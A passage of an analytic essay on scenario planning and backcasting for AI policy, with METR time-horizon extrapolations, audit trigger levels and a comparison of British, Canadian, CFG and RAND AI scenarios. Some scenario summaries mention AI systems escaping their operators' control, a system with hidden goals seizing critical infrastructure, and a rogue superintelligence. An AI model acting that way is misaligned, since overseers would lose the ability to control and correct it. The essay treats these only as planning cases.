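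The same guidance describes crime scripts, which break an offence into preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity. Its examples of post-activity include a getaway driver waiting with the engine running. Arresting the driver may disrupt that robbery, but a robber can also escape on foot.

In the port example, the gang must get into the network, but it doesn't need a stolen password to do so. It could also bribe an employee or exploit a software flaw. Suppose each of these three routes independently has a 10 percent chance of working before the deadline. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the port blocks stolen passwords completely, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. This reduction is useful but far from prevention, and it will be smaller if the gang puts more effort into the other two routes.

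By contrast, if a port can load ships for a week without its network, the gang can't cause the outcome by any route. The analyst can claim that blocking a step prevents the outcome only if the outcome requires that step.

Analysts can test each step by removing it and trying to write another story with the same ending. If they succeed, the step isn't necessary. If they fail, they may just lack imagination, so they should also ask someone who knows how attackers work. The College recommends red teaming, in which analysts put themselves in an opponent's position, and it would suit this check.

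Kishita and colleagues note that researchers have also combined backcasting with fault tree analysis, an engineering technique for diagramming how a system could fail. The engineer puts the failure at the top and connects its causes below with "and" or "or". In the port's tree, "and" would connect a capable AI system, access to the network and the lack of a manual alternative, so eliminating any one of these conditions would prevent the outcome. Under access, "or" would connect the password, the bribe and the software flaw. Any one of them would be enough to give access, so the port would have to block all three.

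Some conditions are necessary only because of how the analyst worded the question. The example asks about an attack by an AI system, so preventing criminals from getting a capable system would guarantee the answer "no", but human hackers could still close the port. A harbour master who cares about the closure, whatever its cause, should ask whether the port will close, not whether an AI system will attack it.

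Analysts looking for warning signs need to find necessary conditions that are otherwise rare. Criminals who want money are necessary for most extortion, but they are always present, so their presence is not a useful warning sign. If an outcome O requires a condition N, the chance of O once N has appeared is P(O) divided by P(N). Suppose the outcome has a 5 percent chance. Seeing the condition raises that to only 5.6 percent if the condition had a 90 percent chance of appearing, but to 50 percent if it had a 10 percent chance.

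The distinction also applies to desired outcomes. Damsø and colleagues worked back from a future in which the Danish region of Zealand supplies all its own energy from renewable sources in 2050. They projected that demand would reach 187 petajoules a year without measures to restrain it, while the region's renewable resources could provide 129. Zealand would therefore have to avoid at least 58 petajoules of demand, and more once conversion losses are included. The researchers say efficiency measures could cut demand to 75 petajoules.

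The region must save some energy, as a matter of arithmetic, but it can choose how. It could insulate more houses and do less about transport, or the reverse. It could also manage with smaller savings if it gave up the goal of self-sufficiency and imported renewable electricity. Claims about politics rarely have such firm support. An analyst who writes that a country "must" pass a certain law by 2027 has usually found only one route, and should check whether a court ruling or a voluntary agreement could achieve the same result.

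### Who chooses the end state

Critics can object that the choice of vision brings the analyst's values into what looks like a technical exercise. The Dutch transport study, for example, defined sustainable transport by environmental criteria alone and considered social and economic effects only when assessing impacts. Someone who thinks cheap travel belongs in a good future would have included it in the end state and might have arrived at a different pathway.

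Defenders can reply that backcasters state their goals openly, so others can challenge them, while forecasters' values are often harder to see. Lovins made a similar complaint about official energy plans, which he thought helped bring about the trends they projected. But an openly stated goal can still reflect only one group's interests. Kishita and colleagues observe that some studies state a goal without saying why it is preferable or for whom.

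Robinson's procedure partly addresses this problem because the analyst can revise the targets after seeing the impacts. If the Dutch study had shown that poorer people could no longer afford to visit their families, the researchers could have added a limit on travel costs and worked backward again. Public participation can also help if it starts before officials set the goal, since citizens who join later can influence only how the goal is reached.

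### Paths that work only on paper

A pathway can be consistent but impossible to carry out. Zealand's regional government has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, find that backcasting often has only a weak link to present policy-making. They suggest ending the exercise with a decision-making method that starts from what people value.

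In *Backcasting*, a worksheet the UK government provides for workshops, participants use coloured dots to mark each event on the timeline as wholly in their control, partly in their control or wholly outside it. They then work out what they need to do about the events they can influence. If the decisive events are all outside their control, they have learned whose help they need but don't yet have a plan.

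Another check is to reason forwards. The futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues worked back from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the plausibility of the two versions of 2060. This can catch steps that seem natural only to someone who already knows the ending. Like Taylor's tracking, it does little to expose a mistaken belief that everyone involved shares.

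Planners can also combine backcasting with forward scenarios to test a pathway against different outside conditions. Kok and colleagues (2011) did this in a project on the future of Europe's water. Participants developed four exploratory scenarios and then built a backcasting timeline within each one. If an action appears in all four timelines, a planner has some reason to start on it before knowing which conditions will develop. An action that appears in only one may have to wait for signs that the matching scenario is under way. Four scenarios can't cover every possibility, so even an action that appears in every timeline may not be necessary.

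## Choosing drivers and assumptions, and setting milestones and thresholds

Before using the cone or backcasting, planners have to decide which drivers to study and which states each driver could take. If the plan includes a response, they also have to decide how far an indicator can rise before work on that response must start.

### Gathering and ranking drivers

Analysts usually begin with a long list of possible drivers. The Government Office for Science suggests horizon scanning, in which a team systematically collects early signs of change, and structured interviews with officials and outsiders. It also suggests Delphi, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires. The panellists usually see one another's answers between rounds without meeting, which makes it harder for one forceful person to sway the rest.

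Experts asked what will change often extrapolate from current events. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how RAND, a US research institute, tried to prevent this when it helped the US Army plan for a period 25 to 30 years ahead. The experts had to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that no major nuclear war had happened. They had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Each expert wrote a list of questions, revised it after seeing everyone else's, then ranked the questions and explained why the answers would matter.

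One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, and another was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. Such questions identify drivers without requiring anyone to predict their course. Sixteen people started the exercise and fourteen finished it. All of them were based at RAND, so the results reflect the experience of one institute.

The next step is driver mapping, in which the group commonly places each driver on a grid, with its importance on one axis and the uncertainty of its course on the other. For a ministry planning for the future of clerical work, workforce ageing is important and fairly predictable, so it belongs in every scenario. How far AI will replace clerks is a critical uncertainty, so the scenarios should differ on it. The group can set aside drivers of little importance.

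People can judge a driver's importance only in relation to a decision. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It chose drivers by asking how much a change in each would alter major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain.

Averaging a group's ratings can hide uncertainty. Suppose half the members are sure that exports of AI chips will rise and the other half are sure they will fall. Everyone rates the driver as predictable, so the average puts it in the wrong corner of the grid. The disagreement is good evidence that the driver is uncertain, so the group should record the spread of opinions as well as the average rating.

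### Listing and removing combinations

Taylor's four drivers allowed 16 combinations, and he picked four of them by judgement. Morphological analysis is a more systematic way to choose. The analyst lists the possible states of each driver, writes out every combination, and strikes out the inconsistent ones.

CFG started with 25 drivers and reduced them to nine. To make the nine as independent of one another as possible, it removed earlier causes, such as chip shortages, and later consequences, such as job losses. This reduces the problem in Taylor's table, where two drivers always changed together.

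Each of the nine drivers had two states and a written definition. For example, the automation of AI research counts as achieved if AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times as fast. Two states per driver give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG looked for pairs and triplets of states that it could rule out, rather than assessing every combination one by one, and published four examples.

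| Combination | Why CFG left it out |
|---|---|
| The US and China race for AI supremacy, but AI has not automated AI research | Governments would probably not make AI a security priority without very rapid progress |
| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no international agreement | The two leads contradict each other |
| Anyone can download very powerful models, but nobody misuses them on a large scale | Plausible, but less relevant to policymakers than misuse |
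| AI has not automated AI research, and nobody knows how to keep very capable AI systems to their developers' goals | The missing method matters less if AI is less capable |

Together, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG then grouped those 210 into ten initial storylines and revised the storylines with help from outside experts.

Each rule that excludes a pair of states removes 128 combinations from the full list, so one mistaken rule can eliminate many futures. The rule about a US–China race is open to doubt. CFG's definition of a race requires only that both governments launch very large projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to outpace each other. They could do that before AI automates research, because they expect it to.

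The rule about the two leads assumes that the leading developer is American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would be behind it, and so literally "less than 1 year ahead". Both definitions would then hold. CFG could have avoided the problem by adding a third state to this driver for a Chinese lead.

CFG wanted to keep the set of scenarios small, so its rule about downloadable models excludes futures it considers plausible. A reader who sees only the final scenarios could mistake the missing futures for unlikely ones. Analysts can prevent this by stating whether they excluded each future as impossible, implausible or merely less useful. CFG deserves credit for publishing its reasons, which outsiders could not otherwise challenge.

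### Testing the assumptions behind a plan

A planner who already has a plan can start from it instead of a list of drivers. RAND developed assumption-based planning for this purpose, and Dewar and colleagues divide the method into five steps.

1. *Find the important assumptions.* An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly should it prove false.
2. *Find the vulnerable ones.* An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period of the plan.
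3. *Define signposts.* These are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. They are a kind of indicator.
4. *Define shaping actions.* The organisation tries to prevent the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be an improvement.
5. *Define hedging actions.* The organisation prepares now in case the assumption fails anyway.

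This use of "important" is narrower than the everyday one. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and spent a lot of money preparing to do so. But this assumption was not important in RAND's sense, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was important, because the Army's concept would be in serious trouble if they didn't.

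Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept, eight of which its planners had never stated. When they later reviewed a sample of the 23, they judged only unstated ones to be arguably important. To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking for choices in the plan and asking what would have to be true for each to be right. A plan to "stress offensive operations", for example, probably relies on some feature of the future that favours attack.

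The method is easy to apply to AI policy. Suppose a regulator relies on outside evaluators to tell it whether AI is accelerating AI research, and assumes they will be free to share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this assumption could fail. The AI company Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, because the details might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The regulator could seek a legal right to the unredacted report as a shaping action, and train its own staff to run some of the tests as a hedge.

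Clear signposts are hard to find. In one of the Army's alternative futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN mission would not show that this was happening, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven missions in seven conflicts would leave room for doubt. They recommend collecting instances for and against, and deciding beforehand how many would be convincing.

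The planner can also use them to decide when to act. If a warning will leave enough time to complete the response, the planner can wait for it. If the warning will come too late, the work should start now. If there will be no warning, waiting is safe only if the response is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed.

If the list of vulnerable assumptions grows too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest dropping those with the lowest risk (roughly, importance multiplied by probability). But they advise doing this reluctantly. Planners could once have dropped the possibility that the Soviet threat in Europe would disappear, because it seemed so unlikely.

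RAND had little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They count theirs a success because Army planners found it useful, but planners can find a method useful even if it doesn't improve their plans. Peter Schwartz, who once led Shell's scenario team, gives a more concrete example. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners saw that political reform in the Soviet Union could open Europe to cheap Soviet gas, so they watched for reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell hedged by working to reduce the platform's cost and by not overpaying for oil companies. After oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the earlier price. This is, however, an insider's account of a success.

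### A cone with numbers

A planner can also give an assumption a number and calculate what follows. METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon, suits this because METR has published it for models going back to 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult tasks are. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

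The driver in this example is the growth of models' time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of 196 days, or about 7 months, for 2019 to 2025. The fast assumption is that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and the slow assumption is that they return to doubling every 7 months.

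If the horizon is 27 hours today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 27 × 2^(t/d) hours.

| Months from November 2026 | Fast edge (d = 3.6) | Slow edge (d = 7) | Fast divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1 |
| 12 | 272 hours | 89 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 | 2,740 hours | 290 hours | 9.4 |
| 36 | 27,600 hours | 950 hours | 29 |

The last column shows how quickly the cone widens. Dividing the fast edge by the slow edge cancels the 27 hours and leaves

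2^(t/d₁) ÷ 2^(t/d₂) = 2^(t(1/d₁ − 1/d₂)),

where d₁ is the shorter doubling time. With d₁ = 3.6 and d₂ = 7, the expression in the inner brackets is about 0.135. After 24 months the ratio is therefore 2^3.24, or about 9.4. It doubles every 7.4 months, since 1 ÷ 0.135 is about 7.4. Two planners who disagree only about the doubling time will make similar plans for next spring and very different ones for 2029.

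### What the calculation leaves out

The horizon could fall outside this cone on either side. The planner has assumed a constant doubling time, but AI that helps with AI research could shorten it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more research work, which might speed up research and produce still better systems. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop. Davidson thinks that the recent acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. If progress stopped altogether, the horizon would stay at 27 hours, far below the slow edge.

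The starting value is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size applied to the 27 hours, the range after 24 months would run from about 126 to 6,300 hours, and the highest value would be 50 times the lowest instead of 9.4 times.

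Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted new statistical models to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which supports the use of a doubling time. But nobody knows whether the pattern continues to tasks of 2,000 hours, which are far longer than any in the data.

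METR's tasks also differ from most real work because they are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse when METR tried tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

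Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the same gap applied at a 50 percent success rate and stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon in real work later than the extrapolation implies, by about 18 months on the fast assumption and 35 months on the slow one. Naam believes the gap is growing.

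His comparison has its own weaknesses. He estimates many of the METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks, not from METR's direct measurements. He also acknowledges the objection that Anthropic, which has published much less of this data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Still, a planner concerned with office work should treat the cone as a guide to AI's performance on well-defined technical tasks, and look for separate evidence about what happens in offices.

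### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

The planner would like to know early which edge of the cone is closer to what will happen. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, recommend deriving a cluster of questions from each scenario. The questions concern nearer events that forecasters can assign probabilities to. Changes in the forecasts, and eventually the answers, show which scenario is developing. This would give planners both a range of scenarios and forecasts that can be checked.

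A good question has a date, a source that will settle it, and an answer that should differ between scenarios. After 12 months, the fast edge is at 272 hours and the slow edge is at 89, so the planner could ask whether METR will have reported a 50 percent horizon above 150 hours for any public model by 30 November 2027. Whether Anthropic will release a new model by the end of 2027 is a poor question here, because the answer is almost certainly yes under either assumption.

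As an invented example, suppose the planner thinks the two assumptions are equally likely, and that the chance of a yes is 80 percent if the fast assumption is right and 10 percent if the slow one is. A yes would then raise the probability of the fast assumption to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or 89 percent, and a no would lower it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or 18 percent.

One question can mislead for reasons that have little to do with AI progress, such as a delay at METR, so Scoblic and Tetlock want clusters of questions. The other questions in a cluster might cover revenue from AI systems that work without supervision, or how often companies let AI finish long projects. Planners shouldn't treat the answers as independent evidence, though, because one breakthrough could change all of them.

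Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. She predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The leading model when she made the forecast had a horizon of about five hours. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

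METR's figure in November was 27 hours, very close to her original median, which she had since given up on. But METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't directly comparable and the match doesn't clearly vindicate her forecast. A forecaster should specify at the start which version of a measure will settle the question, and what happens if someone replaces it.

### Working back from a year of work

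A backcast can use the same numbers. Suppose a government wants independent audits of advanced AI developers to be running before AI systems can complete tasks that would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

The horizon has to double log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) times, or about 6.2 times. This takes 22 months on the fast assumption and 43 months on the slow one, which puts the date at about the start of October 2028 or the middle of 2030.

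Illinois offers a guide to how long the response could take. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the state's law, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The start of 2028 is about 18 months after the signing.

In 18 months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(18/d). For the audits to be ready when it reaches 2,000 hours, preparation must begin at a trigger level of 2,000 ÷ 2^(18/d) hours.

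| | Fast (d = 3.6) | Slow (d = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the threshold of 2,000 hours | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Growth during an 18-month response | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| Trigger level | 63 hours | 337 hours |
| AI reaches the trigger level | April 2027 | January 2029 |

If the government waits for the 337-hour trigger and progress is fast, AI will reach 2,000 hours only nine months later, when the audits are half prepared. If it starts at the 63-hour trigger and progress is slow, the audits will be ready 17 months early, which costs money but doesn't leave AI unaudited at 2,000 hours. If the early start is too expensive, the government could do the cheap work at 63 hours, such as drafting audit standards, and hire most of the auditors later.

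Measurement error makes the lower trigger harder to use. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the reported 27 hours, it is already 62 hours, so the government can't be sure it still has until April. By Dewar and colleagues' rule about warnings, a planner who takes the fast assumption seriously should probably start now.

The 18 months also don't include the time legislators need to write and pass a law. If that takes another year, the whole response takes 30 months, and the trigger level falls to about 103 hours on the slow assumption and about 6 hours on the fast one. AI passed the 6-hour level before November 2026. On the fast assumption, a government starting today will be late if its response takes longer than 22 months.

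Milestones divide the response into steps that someone can check. On the fast assumption, the government might need to publish audit standards by October 2027, approve the first auditors by April 2028 and have the first audits completed by October 2028. These dates are only examples. In a real plan, each date should come from an estimate of how long the next step takes. If the government hasn't approved any auditors by April, officials know at once that they must shorten the remaining work or accept late audits.

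Under the fast assumption, Illinois's audits would begin about nine months before AI reaches 2,000 hours, but they might not be adequate for systems that capable. The planner chose 2,000 hours because a working year is easy to understand, and nothing in particular has to change at that point. A threshold for real use should be based on what the response is meant to do. For example, it could be the point at which a system could carry out a dangerous project that people currently prevent by supervising each week's work.

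### Thresholds in use

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects this acceleration. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

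Because the threshold covers expected progress, it works partly as a trigger level. Anthropic can start on safeguards before the acceleration is complete, which is sensible if the safeguards take months to build. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than observations. Two companies with the same evidence could reach different, defensible conclusions about whether they had met the threshold. A company that relies on expectations should therefore publish its forecast, with a date and a probability, so that others can score it later.

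The observed part of the threshold is also in dispute. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

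*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with different trend lines. It suggests that Anthropic's large Mythos models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If a threshold were set at a doubling of the rate of progress, METR's estimate would meet it but dprkay's would not. METR's estimate deserves more weight because METR saw internal evidence that dprkay didn't, but readers can't judge how much more because of the redactions.

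An indicator can also become unreliable before it reaches the threshold. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could complete most of it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A government that had adopted a trigger level of 63 hours that month would have had no reliable way to tell when AI reached it. METR's harder tasks have since extended the range, but the problem will return. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task takes a year, and METR usually collects about four attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian note that experts already estimate 29 percent of METR's human completion times because METR could not obtain valid measurements.

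METR also measures only some models, and publishes results only for public ones. If a developer uses a stronger model internally for several months before release, the public figure will be several months out of date. On the fast assumption, a delay of 3.6 months would make the reported horizon half the actual one. A planner who relies on public figures should add the expected delay to the response time when calculating the trigger level.

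People may revise a threshold, or what follows from crossing it, as they get close to it. CFG considered a driver in which a leading company crosses one of its own safety thresholds without the required safeguards. In theory the company would have to pause, but CFG was unsure whether it would find a way to continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a public statement, which The Next Web reported in November 2026.

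There can be good reasons to revise a threshold. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026, and a planner whose trigger level depended on the old figures would have been right to update it. Someone who sets a threshold can make honest revisions easier to recognise by deciding in advance who may approve them, and by reporting results against both the old and new versions for a time. A threshold in law is harder for a company to weaken because legislators have to agree to the change, but this also means that correcting a bad threshold may take a year or more.

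## AI scenarios built forward from the present

Government bodies in the UK and Canada, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and RAND have all built AI scenarios forward from present drivers. None of them calls its method the cone of plausibility, but each follows the same logic by varying its assumptions about a few drivers and tracing them to several futures, in most cases for 2030. They generally omit the named baseline scenario and the wild card that are part of the short version of the cone.

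### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or inconsistent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

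For the 2026 set, officials from 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. Most of the experts came from universities and research institutes, but the group also included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. The office kept the original uncertainties and made job losses a separate one, because reviewers wanted it to distinguish how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. It then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties.

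| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and most people can use the best systems. A high score for security means that AI systems do what their operators intend and that criminals do less harm with them.

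The scenarios follow three technological trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. Few people lose their jobs in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, attackers generally outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape their operators' control.

In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches most people at most mental tasks. These two scenarios come closest to a baseline, but their labour markets are very different. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth because laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. The two scenarios have the same capability score but differ on every other driver,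 so the scores don't show how much each of those drivers contributes to the gap in employment.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks. The leading system developed hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure. Its owners dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China.

The office's view of what is plausible changed in less than three years. It replaced "AI Disappoints" with Slow Burn because it now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also lowered the capability score of "AI Wild West" from 3 to 1 when it turned that scenario into Open Frontier. The scale is relative to the present, so even a 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

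The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. To make room, it merged two scenarios about advanced AI, "AI on a Knife Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", into Take-Off. "AI on a Knife Edge" had scored 4 for safety, while Take-Off scores 1. The 2026 set therefore has only one scenario at the highest level of capability, in which people have lost control.

### The Canadian workshop

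On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the results. Participants received a background paper on the scenarios in advance, so they spent the day discussing existing scenarios.

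The scenarios vary three things by 2030.

- *Capability* has five levels: a stall, a plateau, continued fast progress, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people at most or all mental tasks, and superintelligence, which vastly exceeds them.
- *Controllability* is either high or low.
- *The number of leading developers* is many, two or one.

This gives 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, combinations, from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected five scenarios.

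- *AI Stall*: AI is barely more capable than today, but more reliable and in wide use.
- *Precarious Precipice*: AI is very capable and mostly controllable, and could be one breakthrough away from superintelligence.
- *Hypercompetition*: two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- *Hyperpower*: a single company or state controls the only one.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody controls the superintelligence.

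They focused on extreme scenarios because these are more challenging and governments tend to neglect them. They did not include AGI as a separate stage because they expected anyone who had it to reach superintelligence almost immediately by running many copies of it at high speed.

They also describe the assumptions behind three of their own scenarios as highly unrealistic. They included a five-year stall only to mark the lower limit of what could happen. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers are aiming to do so. For a reader who shares these doubts, only Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI remain. This fits with one of the recommendations, which is to prevent AGI and superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable.

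The selection is still useful for contingency planning. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. That is a reason to have a plan for each scenario, but not a basis for deciding how much to spend on each. Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence, and an official could easily mistake that proportion for a probability, as with Taylor's four scenarios.

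### The CFG and RAND scenarios

CFG published five storylines in July 2025: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Its group of 20 outside experts came from universities, civil society and government. CFG left out people who worked directly for AI companies to keep the group independent of commercial interests. As a result, the group lacked company researchers' knowledge of systems that nobody outside has seen.

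The storylines run year by year into the early 2030s, and some share their opening years until an event separates them. In Plateau, for example, developers complete a very large training run in 2027. In one ending, the run brings little improvement and progress stalls. In another, it works better, but cyberattacks then disrupt development. This layout comes closer to Taylor's tracking test than the British and Canadian descriptions of 2030 do, because a reader can see which event separates two futures and question whether it would have that effect.

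The experts influenced the main events of the scenarios as well as the details. CFG had first assumed that a state-backed race between the US and China would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought the two sides could remain rivals for years without fighting, so CFG wrote both endings.

CFG also estimated, for the storylines, the computing power of each year's largest training run and AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks on which METR compares AI with human experts. CFG warns readers to compare the trends and not rely on any single figure. Even so, an outsider can compare figures like these with later events more easily than a description such as "rapid progress".

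*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel et al., RAND, 2025) presents eight scenarios about AGI and world politics. They differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain power from it.

### Which drivers recur

The table compares the drivers in the three sets that list them most explicitly.

| Driver | UK, 2026 | Canada, 2025 | CFG, 2025 |
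|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | Included | Included | Included, as useful AI agents and automated AI research |
| How many developers lead | Included, together with public access | Included | Included, as a clear front-runner and downloadable models |
| Whether people can control AI | Included, together with misuse | Included | Included, separately from misuse |
| Relations between countries | Included | Appears only in the implications and responses | Included, as a US–China race, the size of the US lead and an international agreement |
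| Adoption | Included | Left out | Left out as a consequence of other drivers |
| Job losses | Included | Left out | Left out as a consequence of other drivers |

Capability, control and the number of leading developers appear in all three. The groups shared advisers, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. CFG consulted Cass-Beggs and da Mota, as well as Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later advised the British project.

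The British team put control and misuse on a single scale, which made it hard to describe a world in which AI obeys its operators but some of those operators are criminals. The Transformation Economy scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security, although serious misuse persists in it. The two problems need different remedies. Better training methods could stop an AI system from deceiving its owner, but they would do nothing about an owner who wants to commit fraud.

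None of the three sets makes public opposition a separate driver, though all three teams considered it. The Government Office for Science includes it under adoption and acknowledges that trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI. CFG defined a backlash as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It dropped this driver because a backlash would affect the outcome through other drivers, such as an international agreement. This reasonably avoids counting the same influence twice, but it leaves officials without a scenario in which voters are the main obstacle.

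The British set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it. The office generally assumed that better AI leads to more adoption, while admitting that law, culture or cost could prevent this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, presents slow adoption as one of the main expert positions. Its supporters point to electricity, which took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Their opponents reply that software can spread almost instantly, and that sufficiently capable AI could help companies adopt it. The dispute is unsettled, so planners have good reason to write scenarios for both fast and slow adoption.

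### How few combinations the scenarios cover

| Set | How the drivers vary | Possible combinations | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Five drivers with two outcomes each | 32 | 5 |
| UK, 2026 | Six drivers with five scores each | 15,625 | 5 |
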